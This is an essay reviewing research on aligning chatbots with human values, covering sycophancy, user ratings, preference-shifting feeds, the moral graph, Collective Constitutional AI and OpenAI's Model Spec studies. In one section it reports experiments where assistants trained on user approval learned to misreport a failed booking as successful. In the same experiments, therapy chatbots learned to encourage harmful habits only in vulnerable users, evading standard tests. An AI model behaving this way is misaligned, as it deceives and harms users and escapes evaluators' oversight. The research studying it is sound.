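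*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely abandoned an answer when a user objected, but every version with further training did so to some degree. Developers can therefore produce a sycophantic model without user ratings, and removing those ratings won't necessarily eliminate the sycophancy.

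### What people give a thumbs-up

Ratings from users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, show a related problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to search more than 500,000 rated interactions for three risks. A conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, make moral judgments for her, or take over decisions that should reflect her own values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

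The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own, and many of these users expressed regret. For example, some had sent personal messages that Claude wrote and later felt the words weren't theirs. But ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't noticed the errors and so had no reason to mark the conversation down.

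This evidence is only suggestive. Users choose whether to leave a rating, the rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. Severe risks were also rare. The most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model favored such replies. They had Claude write up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite them, and kept the reply that the reward model scored highest. Anthropic had trained this model to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting by its scores barely changed how often the chosen reply was risky. The model didn't strongly favor risky replies, as raw ratings might have suggested it would, but it didn't discourage them either.

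### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues studied what could happen if developers trained directly for users' approval. They used language models to play the users because experimenting on real people would have been costly and ethically doubtful. In one setting, an assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, and the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users discussed harmful habits with a chatbot that acted as a therapist. Some gave better ratings when it encouraged the habits, and it learned to do so.

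The researchers then made most of the simulated users in the therapy setting reward sound advice. Even when only 2 percent rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits, the chatbot learned to recognize these users from context and encourage them, while it advised everyone else appropriately. It could win approval from both groups this way, whereas encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98 percent.

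This makes the behavior hard to find. In a random sample of 100 conversations, only about two would involve a vulnerable user, so even very harmful replies would hardly change an average score. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, which were only partly effective. Adding safety training data improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests but had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying but learned to steer people away from booking.

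These experiments show that such targeting can happen, but they don't measure how often it would happen with real users. The researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, and the models were small by today's standards. Still, such targeting can arise even if most people aren't easy to manipulate. Paid annotation mostly avoids this risk because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can't exploit her weaknesses. A chatbot that remembers past conversations may have a lot of information about its user.

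### When the system changes what people want

In these experiments, the chatbot exploited what its users already wanted. A system can also raise its score by changing what people want. The kidney studies found that people's answers vary even when no system is influencing them, which makes such influence harder to detect.

There is good evidence that a feed can change its users' political opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Bocconi University. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative, but the researchers found no effect on which party users identified with.

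Switching the algorithm off didn't have the opposite effect. The University of St.Gallen explains that people kept following the accounts they had started to follow while it was on. This also complicates the Twitter audit, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge, because a chronological timeline shows the accounts people follow, and the algorithm may have influenced which ones they chose. The experiment doesn't show that changing people's opinions increased engagement, since the change could have been a side effect.

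Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how a system could come to change people's preferences without anyone intending it. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first showing is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a believer, and each later showing is worth +100. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0. If the system adds up how Bob feels at each step, showing him conspiracy theories for *H* steps gives a total of

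$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

From the third step on, this gives a higher total than doing nothing. After ten steps the total is 800, though by Bob's original preferences the same steps are worth −1,000. Recommendation systems that maximize total engagement over time use roughly this kind of sum, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

The obvious fix is to judge the system by a different version of Bob. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards:

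| Whose judgment counts | What the system does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Converts him, if it plans at least three steps ahead | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Bob at the end | Converts him, even with only one step | Ignores everything he wanted before |
| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone | Would stop a Bob who began as a believer from changing his mind |
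| Bob as he would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him do better than that |
| Bob at each moment, with no influence allowed | Leaves him alone | May rule out most useful actions |
| Bob now, ignoring the future | Leaves him alone | Favors clickbait, which people enjoy now and resent later |
| One privileged Bob, such as a more reflective one | Depends on what that Bob wants | Somebody has to decide which Bob is right |
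| Every Bob, none of whom may end up worse off | Leaves him alone | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |

Leaving Bob alone seems right, but we can't tell why from the numbers. They would be the same if the system played him jazz, which he disliked at first and then came to love, and many people would be glad of that influence. Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story can make the influence seem desirable. To tell the two cases apart, designers need a view about which changes are good for people or which ways of causing them are legitimate.

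A reflective standard comes closest to what most people mean by their real values, and it also underlies coherent extrapolated volition. But clicks don't show what a more reflective Bob would want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that systems inevitably shape people's preferences, and that developers should therefore govern that influence so that people aren't manipulated and endorse the changes on reflection. The aim is sensible, but endorsement is hard to test after the fact. Bob the believer may reflect at length and still approve of what happened to him. Bob could give better evidence beforehand, if the system told him what it planned to show him and how that tends to affect people.

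Carroll and colleagues found no standard that works in every case. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

### When behavioral data is useful

Despite these problems, developers have good reasons to keep using behavioral data. Surveys are expensive and most users never answer one, so platforms rarely know people's stated preferences. Sharma and colleagues' sample contained more than twice as many rated interactions as Community Alignment has comparisons from paid annotators. Stated preferences also have faults. For example, people may say they want serious news because it sounds respectable.

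Ratings are most reliable when users can judge the result immediately. If an assistant gives the applicant a broken link, her thumbs-down is excellent evidence of a mistake, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. She is much less able to judge that evening whether the assistant was right to call her essay strong. The booking assistant's users couldn't judge its work either, because they couldn't see the error.

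Behavioral data is also safer to use for detecting problems than as a training target. OpenAI's A/B tests did not reveal the sycophancy, but early usage and feedback from the full release helped the company recognize it within days. A developer can investigate a sudden change in ratings without training the model to maximize them.

Asking for a rating later would help with advice whose results take time. The applicant could rate the assistant after the next admissions round, when she knows whether she got in. A later rating wouldn't help with Bob, who is more satisfied at the end than at the beginning. To find out whether a system has changed what its users want, developers need to compare those users with similar people who didn't use it, much as the experiment on X compared its two feeds.

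## The moral graph: interviewing people about what they value

A thumbs-up shows that the nursing applicant liked a reply, but not what she was looking for in it. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) proposed having a chatbot interview people about what matters to them in a situation, then asking them which of the resulting values are wiser. OpenAI funded the work, and 500 Americans took part in a trial.

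### Values as criteria of choice

The proposal starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of a value as a criterion that people use to make choices and that isn't merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might want one that is intimate and open for business. Intimacy counts as a value because it is part of what she cherishes in the friendship, while being open matters only because she needs somewhere to eat.

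The philosopher Ruth Chang added that when two values conflict, a person can sometimes find a more comprehensive value that explains when each should come first. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of honesty and tact, which respect for the other person might reconcile. An assistant with that value might ask the nursing applicant whether she wants to hear about the faults tonight.

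The definition makes the most difference on divisive questions. In one of the trial's prompts, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks a chatbot what she should do. Klingefjord and colleagues contrast four kinds of guidance for the reply:

| Kind of guidance | From one side | From the other |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Left-wing abortion policies | Right-wing abortion policies |
| Slogan or rule | "Pro-choice" | Follow the religious leader |
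| Value in one word | Freedom | Tradition |
| Criterion of choice | Does the reply encourage her to decide for herself? | Does it help her find wiser, more experienced people to talk to? |

The sides conflict directly in the first two rows. But a single reply could meet both criteria in the last row by leaving the decision to the girl and suggesting that she talk to someone she trusts.

One-word values are too vague to judge a reply by, so Klingefjord and colleagues describe a value by what people pay attention to when they act on it. They distinguish three versions of honesty, in which a person attends to the limits of her evidence, to how her words might mislead, or to whether the words feel true to herself. Blair and colleagues found similar variety in what people meant by "respect".

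### From an interview to a values card

In Moral Graph Elicitation, a participant first chooses a prompt and writes what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asks what she pays attention to in similar choices. If she gives a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule protects. If she gets stuck, it can ask for a story from her own life or about someone she admires.

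The chatbot checks that the participant's criteria aren't just means to some other end. It then writes a *values card* with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The participant can ask for changes until she is satisfied. One card, "Igniting Curiosity", came from a prompt about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. It lists moments when someone's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide people toward their passions.

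Many people produce nearly the same card, so the system merges duplicates. It searches for cards with similar lists and asks a language model whether any expresses the same value. Two cards match only if someone following one would attend to exactly the same things as someone following the other. If there is a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it represents her. Otherwise, the system adds her card to the pool.

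In the trial, 97 percent of participants completed a card. Merging the cards left 85 distinct values. When the researchers checked afterward, 95 percent of participants felt the merged card represented them well.

### Asking which value is wiser

The participants then compare other people's values by judging whether someone who moved from one to the other would have become wiser in a particular context, such as "when motivation is an issue". They don't say which value they like better. The researchers define the second value as wiser if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the first. The second might clarify what was important about the first or balance it against other concerns.

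This is an unusual question, so GPT-4 writes a short story to illustrate each change. In one story, the narrator relies on discipline but feels exhausted and uninspired. A conversation about astronomy then leads to hours of happy research, and the narrator concludes that curiosity is a better route to personal growth. Each participant reads three stories and answers yes, no or not sure.

If most participants agree that the change is a gain in wisdom, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. The cards and arrows form the *moral graph*. Some pairs remain unconnected. For instance, participants considered curiosity wiser than discipline but didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, because each matters in its own way.

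### How a value rises to the top

*OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the trial of its method, gives a simple example of a chain of judgments. Participants thought that helping people explore their options was wiser than giving them a bulleted list of viewpoints, and that helping them think critically about the viewpoints was wiser still. With one card for each approach, the arrows run from *list* to *explore* to *critique*.

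Klingefjord and colleagues rank the cards with PageRank, the method that Google's founders developed to rank web pages. Imagine a reader who starts at a random card. At each step she follows an arrow 85 percent of the time, the usual setting, and otherwise jumps to a random card. If no arrow leads onward, she always jumps. A card's score is the share of time she spends on it. If random jumps give each card a share *b*, the scores are

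$$\text{list} = b \qquad \text{explore} = b + 0.85b = 1.85b \qquad \text{critique} = b + 0.85(1.85b) \approx 2.57b$$

The scores must add up to 1, so *b* is about 0.18, and the cards get 18, 34 and 47 percent. *Explore* and *critique* each have one arrow pointing to them, but *critique* ranks first because it improves on *explore*, which itself improves on another card.

*Critique* would still rank first if only one of 100 participants had proposed it and 60 had proposed *list*. This is what the researchers mean by reconciling values instead of counting votes. A view that few people started with can rank above the most common one if many people recognize it as better.

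The graph still relies on voting, since a majority decides each arrow. In the trial, majorities formed one small Condorcet cycle, and the researchers ignored its arrows. The ranking also assumes that *critique* is wiser than *list*, a comparison that participants may never have made. Klingefjord and colleagues think such inferences hold over at least one step but call for more research.

The ranking also depends on how well the system merges cards. If the system left seven near-copies of *list* unmerged and each pointed to *explore*, *explore* would narrowly overtake *critique*, even though nobody had changed their mind about which was wiser.

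### The trial with 500 Americans

The researchers recruited a sample that matched the United States population in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants could choose a prompt about abortion, one about homework, or one asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used. Half of the participants finished within 15 minutes, and the final graph had 100 arrows.

Afterward, 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented by the process. The researchers also showed participants their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 percent said their value had ended up in a fair position. Both figures are high for such divisive topics, but the second covers only a small part of the graph. Elsewhere, Klingefjord and colleagues describe that second figure as the share who endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim, because someone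 can accept a result as fair and still prefer their own value.

Two comparison groups of 300 used the method behind Collective Constitutional AI, in which people vote on proposed rules for a chatbot. The interview process scored higher on every relevant survey question. But people may enjoy a chatbot's attention more than voting on strangers' statements, so the higher scores don't show that the interviews captured their values more accurately.

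The Meaning Alignment Institute also reports many instances in which a Republican and a Democrat had voted for different values, but each judged the same third value wiser than their own. A single pair of people counts as an instance, and the report doesn't give a rate, so this shows only that agreement across party lines is possible. Participants also seldom disagreed about an arrow's direction, which is better evidence of agreement. At the time of the first report, 71 possible arrows had enough votes to consider, and the researchers dropped only two because people disagreed about which value was wiser.

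The parties agreed on what a chatbot should consider but still disagreed about abortion itself. Even so, 75 percent of participants said they had gained respect for the others.

The researchers also wanted to know whether the graph would bring out the values of people with relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. A language model found 60 conversations in which participants said they had considered or had an abortion. These conversations produced 20 different values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in about 13 of the 60 conversations (22 percent). As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this value rose to the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes.

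This result is interesting, but it concerns one value, and more than three-quarters of the conversations produced other values. Klingefjord and colleagues write that the process "often" brings such values to the top. To show that, they would need to follow the other 19 and repeat the test on other subjects.

### Six criteria for an alignment target

Klingefjord and colleagues call the moral graph an *alignment target*, meaning a data structure that developers can turn into a training objective. They propose six criteria for a good one:

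| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | Clear guidance for particular situations | A sample conversation |
| Generalizable | Values that carry over to new situations | Votes on cards from other prompts |
| Scalable | Wiser values as more people take part | The rise of "Informed Autonomy" |
| Robust | Resistance to outside influence | Satisfaction among people who began with slogans |
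| Legitimate | Endorsement by the people affected | Survey answers |
| Auditable | A target that people can inspect and trace | The published graph |

The trial tested legitimacy most thoroughly, but participants judged only the process. The Meaning Alignment Institute acknowledges that participants hadn't used a model trained on the graph, and that satisfaction will probably fall once a graph has consequences some of them dislike.

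To test generalizability, the study mixed cards from each participant's own prompt with cards from the other two, and participants chose the ones that would be wise to apply. They chose 38.2 percent of the cards from their own prompt and 38.3 percent of the others. The values evidently carried over, but this result counts against the claim that values depend heavily on context. If cards about homework suit a question about abortion as well as cards written for that question, the cards may be less specific than they seem.

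The evidence that the graph is fine-grained is a conversation about a child who doesn't want to take his Ritalin. One of the researchers played the parent, and GPT-4 drew on cards from the graph. The cards gave it more definite guidance than general principles did in a similar conversation, but a single demonstration shows only that they can do so.

The trial tested robustness only indirectly. People whose first message sounded ideological were as satisfied with their values as everyone else, so the interview didn't alienate them. But nobody tried to manipulate the graph, and the researchers left testing against determined attackers for later work. The design makes the process partly auditable. Anyone can trace a winning value back to what individual participants wrote, but tracing a chatbot's reply back to the graph would require a trained model.

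None of the six criteria directly measures whether a system that follows the cards gives the replies people had in mind. A graph could do well on all six and still misguide a chatbot if participants and the model understood the cards differently.

### Whether the interviewer shapes the answers

The same language model asks the questions, writes the cards and composes the stories, so its biases could affect every step. In one published transcript, for example, a participant began by writing that the girl would be committing murder. The chatbot asked the participant about her own life and eventually wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", with instructions for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs.

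She approved of the card for Christians only, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card would guide only its interactions with her, which was misleading because the project aimed to produce one model for everyone. She repeated her condition and the chatbot thanked her for submitting the value, but the transcript shows no sign that it changed the card. Klingefjord and colleagues present this conversation as a successful example of finding the value beneath an ideological statement.

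Most participants endorsed their cards, which is decent evidence that the chatbot didn't grossly misrepresent them. But the chatbot may have given people some of the values on their cards, just as the suggestions in Blair and colleagues' chat system may have. Edelman and colleagues warn of this problem in long conversations with a model. They are criticizing unstructured text, but the criticism also applies to the interview. Researchers could test for the problem by having two different models interview the same people and comparing the cards.

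The stories need a similar test. A well-written story about a weary disciplinarian who discovers astronomy makes curiosity look wise. An equally good story could describe someone who pursued every passing interest, finished nothing, and came to value discipline. If different participants read the two stories and both groups saw a gain in wisdom, the arrow would reflect the storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people, and suggest using real changes of mind from users' conversations instead.

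### Whether "wiser" conceals a moral theory

The method assumes that a worthwhile rule protects some deeper good. But many religious believers and followers of Kant think some acts are simply forbidden. When such a person says that abortion is murder, she is making a claim about what is permissible, and a card about finding experienced mentors doesn't address that claim. The Meaning Alignment Institute concedes that a rule isn't always based on a value. In those cases, the chatbot tends to look for something else the person cares about.

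The format may therefore favor some moral outlooks over others. The participant's card about religious adherence ended up in a part of the graph where the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasizes the user's conscience. She might see this as a more liberal view of religion rather than a wiser version of her own.

Edelman and colleagues defend taking a stance on the form of values by comparing that form to a grammar, which determines how people may put sentences together but not what they say. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a grammar in which prohibitions are hard to express isn't neutral about morality. But as Baum argued, every method of measuring values involves some choice like this, and Edelman and colleagues at least state their definition openly. Designers could reduce the bias by adding a second kind of card for things a person thinks nobody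 may do.

Some conflicts will remain whatever the format. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may require one side to lose, and suggest separate models or a vote for these. The kidney cases are an example, because two patients can't receive the same kidney even if people find a third value they agree on.

### Whether people agree on more than words

The Meaning Alignment Institute attributes the agreement partly to the question participants were asked. It says people will always disagree about exactly how a model should respond, but they agree much more about what it should take into account. The disagreement may return when the model has to write a reply. Two participants might both want the girl to talk to someone with more life experience, but one pictures her pastor and the other a woman who has had an abortion. Both could accept the card and still disagree about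 whom the chatbot should suggest.

The lists on the cards narrow this gap, and agreement about what to consider can still rule out bad replies, such as a lecture. Researchers could test how much agreement remains by generating replies from the winning cards and showing them to people on both sides. The institute planned to check whether such replies expressed participants' values as intended.

### Training a model on these values

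The 2024 paper outlined how to train a model on the graph but left the training to later work. A language model would identify the context of each conversation and look up the highest-ranked value for that context. Annotators or another model would then score replies by how well they followed that value, and developers could train on the scores with RLHF. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were already fine-tuning a model on a new, larger graph and would soon know whether users preferred that model.

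The Meaning Alignment Institute doesn't appear to have published that model. Its closest release is *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), a version of Meta's small open model Llama 3.1. To build its training data, the developers collected harmful, emotionally heavy and exploratory questions, had a language model work out what would be important to consider in each situation, and generated replies that took this into account. The trained model shows users which parts of its answer each value supposedly inspired.

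This model uses the values-card idea, but its values came from a language model's reasoning and not from interviews with the public, so testing it can't show whether the trial's graph improves a chatbot. The developers had 78 crowd workers judge its replies to new questions. The workers found the replies more interesting and novel, but the developers didn't consider the findings conclusive. On the grant page *Wise AI*, Klingefjord had promised an academic paper, a model and a data set, but according to the model's documentation, no paper accompanies it.

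In July 2025 the group announced a broader research program called full-stack alignment, which seeks to align AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time. Edelman and colleagues argue that a well-aligned model isn't enough if the company running it has the wrong incentives. For example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure in a recommendation system, then a count of daily users for the company, and finally quarterly revenue for investors.

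Their remedy is *thick models of value*, which record people's reasons and social commitments as well as their choices. They give the moral graph as an example and propose applications ranging from personal assistants to markets and democratic regulation. They say such models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

A much smaller experiment could test the moral graph directly. Developers could train one copy of a model on the values that participants ranked highest and another on values that a language model proposed, then have members of the public compare the replies without knowing which copy wrote them. If people couldn't tell the difference or liked both equally, the interviews would have done little to improve the replies, though participants might still value having had a say.

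## Public input into the rules that chatbots follow

The developer of the nursing applicant's chatbot decided much about its reply before she typed anything. Developers write documents describing how their models should behave, then train the models to follow them. These rules apply to everyone who uses the product, so a developer who wants them to reflect users' values has to ask many people and settle their disagreements. Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried this with about a thousand people.

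### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, with a method called *Constitutional AI*. The developers write a list of principles, known as a constitution, in the form "Choose the response that is more X". A language model reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices replace human comparisons in teaching the chatbot to avoid harm, but people still compare replies for helpfulness. In 2023, Claude's constitution had 58 principles. Anthropic's employees had chosen them, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

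In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) tested having the public supply the principles. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public participation in technology, recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people familiar with generative AI, because participants in an early trial without this filter had submitted off-topic statements. The filter made the answers more usable, but it excluded people who pay no attention to AI, even though it may still affect them.

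Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. Each person had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. Together they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense and statements that training couldn't implement, such as a proposal that the AI report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.

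To choose among them, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and each statement's score was

$$\text{GAC} = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B})$$

Suppose 95 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B agree with a statement. If group A contains 90 percent of the participants, about 92 percent of all participants agree, but the statement scores only 0.57. A statement with 86 percent support in each group scores 0.74, although it is less popular overall. The researchers accepted statements with scores down to about 0.72, which gave the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

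At that cutoff, either group could block a statement, however small the group was. This protects a minority much better than pooling everyone's votes, as long as Polis sorts the minority into its own group. People who share an unusual view but otherwise vote like everyone else get no protection.

The cutoff also excluded the questions that divided people most. For example, it excluded both a statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. A chatbot trained on the public constitution will still face such conflicts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

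Participants agreed about most statements. On the median statement, the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed was 75 percentage points. But it is easy to agree that an AI should be respectful, and Huang and colleagues note that people who accept a principle may disagree about how to apply it. People who accept the same card in the moral graph may also disagree about how to apply it.

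About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on serving people with disabilities, and more often described behavior to encourage than behavior to avoid.

### How the public's model compared

The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
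|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The two ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 22-point lead means winning about 53 percent of comparisons, so people hardly preferred one model to the other. Huang and colleagues describe the difference in harmlessness as barely statistically significant, whereas Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post about the same project, reports no significant difference.

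The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard bias test, including disability, though Anthropic calls the difference small. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model declined more often than the other model to give opinions on political survey questions. Both behaviors are consistent with the public's emphasis on objectivity.

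Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measured how closely the model followed its constitution. Paid raters compared the models, not the participants who had voted on the principles. Anthropic also trained both models on the same prompts, which it says was probably a mistake. Some of those prompts may have had little to do with the public's principles. The experiment shows that developers can train a capable model on principles from the public, but it gives only weak evidence that the model behaved as those people wanted.

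Even this limited result required the researchers to make many decisions. They merged similar statements by hand and rewrote them as instructions to the model. An early version of the training gave harmlessness too much weight, and the models responded to "hey" by apologizing for previous harmful replies. Anthropic doubts that its team could have done the training without close help from the developers of Constitutional AI, so a public body repeating the exercise would depend heavily on the company.

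### OpenAI's survey about the Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the document sets out a chain of command for resolving conflicting instructions. Some rules are fixed, such as those against helping people build bombs, while others are defaults that developers or users can change.

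The Spec already covers the nursing applicant's case. The model should be polite but shouldn't tell white lies that amount to sycophancy, so by default it may soften its criticism but shouldn't call a weak essay strong. She can ask it to be harsher, as users can ask ChatGPT to roast them, but she had no part in setting the default.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of whether people agree with such rules. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English, but they could explain their answers in their native languages. Reading the whole Spec would have been impractical, so each person reviewed five to twenty prompts on subjects where the right behavior is open to dispute. For each prompt, they ranked four replies and gave their reasons. OpenAI had generated most of the replies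 to represent different views of a good answer.

A language model, the Model Spec Ranker, then ranked the same replies according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the ranker about 80 percent of the time on average when it used GPT-5 Thinking. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. The disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

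The 80 percent figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, which may differ from the Spec itself because many of its rules are open to interpretation. OpenAI also concedes that the ranker had learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced its rankings. It might therefore have agreed with participants partly because it could predict what people like. Researchers could check this by giving the ranker no Spec, or one with some rules reversed. If agreement stayed near 80 percent, the Spec's text would explain little of it.

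### Turning disagreements into proposals

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the cases where participants and the ranker differed, proposed new wording, and kept the wording that made the ranker agree with participants more often. In the other method, a researcher read participants' answers and then proposed changes, and a reasoning model judged whether participants' written explanations supported those changes.

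The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a person can't read the answers of a million participants. The automated method can handle more data, but it relies on the ranker to judge its own proposals, so any mistake in how the ranker interprets the Spec carries over into the new wording.

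OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. The website OwnYourAI gives the new wording of one adopted change, which allows political content about any topic, party or politician for a broad or unspecified audience, as long as the content doesn't exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them.

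Many participants also wanted the model to tailor political content to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because campaigns might use it to target individuals on a large scale. A large share wanted erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI didn't adopt immediately. OwnYourAI attributes such decisions to complex risks and implementation difficulties.

OpenAI's refusal on political targeting seems reasonable, because participants had judged single replies. A voter may find a tailored leaflet useful, but a million of them could distort an election, and participants were not asked to consider that. They also did not weigh erotica against child safety or the risk that users would become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. OpenAI lists both omissions among the study's limitations.

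OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. A participant who ranked a partisan speech above a refusal might have wanted the model to write speeches for every side, or might have just liked that speech. The new rule on political content fits the first explanation better. OpenAI acknowledges that it would have to ask people about each proposed change and its effects on the model's behavior to know what they wanted.

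### CoVal's criteria

In January 2026, OpenAI's researchers released more of what the participants had written. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a data set of criteria for judging replies to 986 prompts. After ranking the four replies, each participant rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own, which other participants didn't see.

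In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants generally wanted the reply to warn him about the legal penalties. They also gave positive average ratings to stating a clear moral objection and to keeping a neutral tone that neither scolds nor applauds him, but few replies could do both well.

The data set has two versions. *CoVal-full* keeps about 15,000 criteria, including conflicting ones. For *CoVal-core*, language models and human reviewers merged similar criteria and kept up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that seemed compatible with each other.

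To score a reply with the full version, Hitzig and colleagues multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. They add up these numbers for the criteria the reply meets, then divide by the highest achievable total. The nursing applicant's prompt might have three criteria:

| Criterion | Average rating | Raters | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the fault most likely to get her rejected | 6 | 16 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
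| Mentions something she did well | 10 | 1 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Rewrites the essay for her | −5 | 16 | −5 × 2 = −10 |

A reply that meets only the first criterion scores 12/22, or 0.55. If it also rewrites the essay, its score drops to 2/22, or 0.09. In the simpler core version, a reply that meets three of four criteria scores 0.75.

The fourth root gives only slightly more weight to criteria that many people rated. In the example, one enthusiastic participant has almost as much influence as sixteen people who gave a criterion an average of 6. Averaging also hides disagreement. If eight people rate a criterion 10 and eight rate it −10, it contributes nothing, just like a criterion that nobody cares about.

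### Testing the criteria on new replies

The participants had written their criteria after seeing the original replies, so Hitzig and colleagues ran a second study with new replies. For each of 140 prompts, they took the reply that participants had ranked highest and had a language model rewrite it twice, once to meet more of the crowd's criteria and once to be generally clearer and more helpful. The three versions were then ranked by 982 people, including 685 from the original study and 297 new participants from 31 countries.

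Individual raters preferred the reply with the higher CoVal score a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This held for both versions of CoVal and both groups of raters. The researchers also averaged everyone's rankings into one order per prompt. The full version's scores matched that order on 75 percent of reply pairs, and the core version's on 76 percent.

The two results differ because raters disagreed with one another. Hitzig and colleagues show how often two raters chose the same reply only as a line on a chart, but a rough calculation gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose 70 percent of raters side with the majority on every pair. Scores that identify the majority's choice 75 percent of the time would then match an individual rater's choice this often:

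$$0.75 \times 0.70 + 0.25 \times 0.30 = 0.60$$

If 70 percent of raters preferred one of two options, two raters would agree 58 percent of the time (0.70² + 0.30²). If real majorities were about that size, the criteria predicted a person's choice about as well as another rater's choice would have. Always guessing the majority's favorite would have been right 70 percent of the time. InstructGPT's screened annotators agreed more often, about 73 percent of the time, but OpenAI had picked CoVal's prompts because people's values conflict on them.

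The scores did worse on the original replies, matching the crowd's order on 61 percent of pairs in the full version and 58 percent in the core version. This is surprising, because predictions usually get worse on new material. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two studies, because the original replies covered a wider range of scores. But they also found that predictions improve as the gap between scores grows, so a wider range should have made the original replies easier to rank. A likelier explanation is that one of the three new replies was written to meet the criteria, so the second study tested the kind of difference that the criteria describe. The lower figures may therefore be a better guide to ordinary replies.

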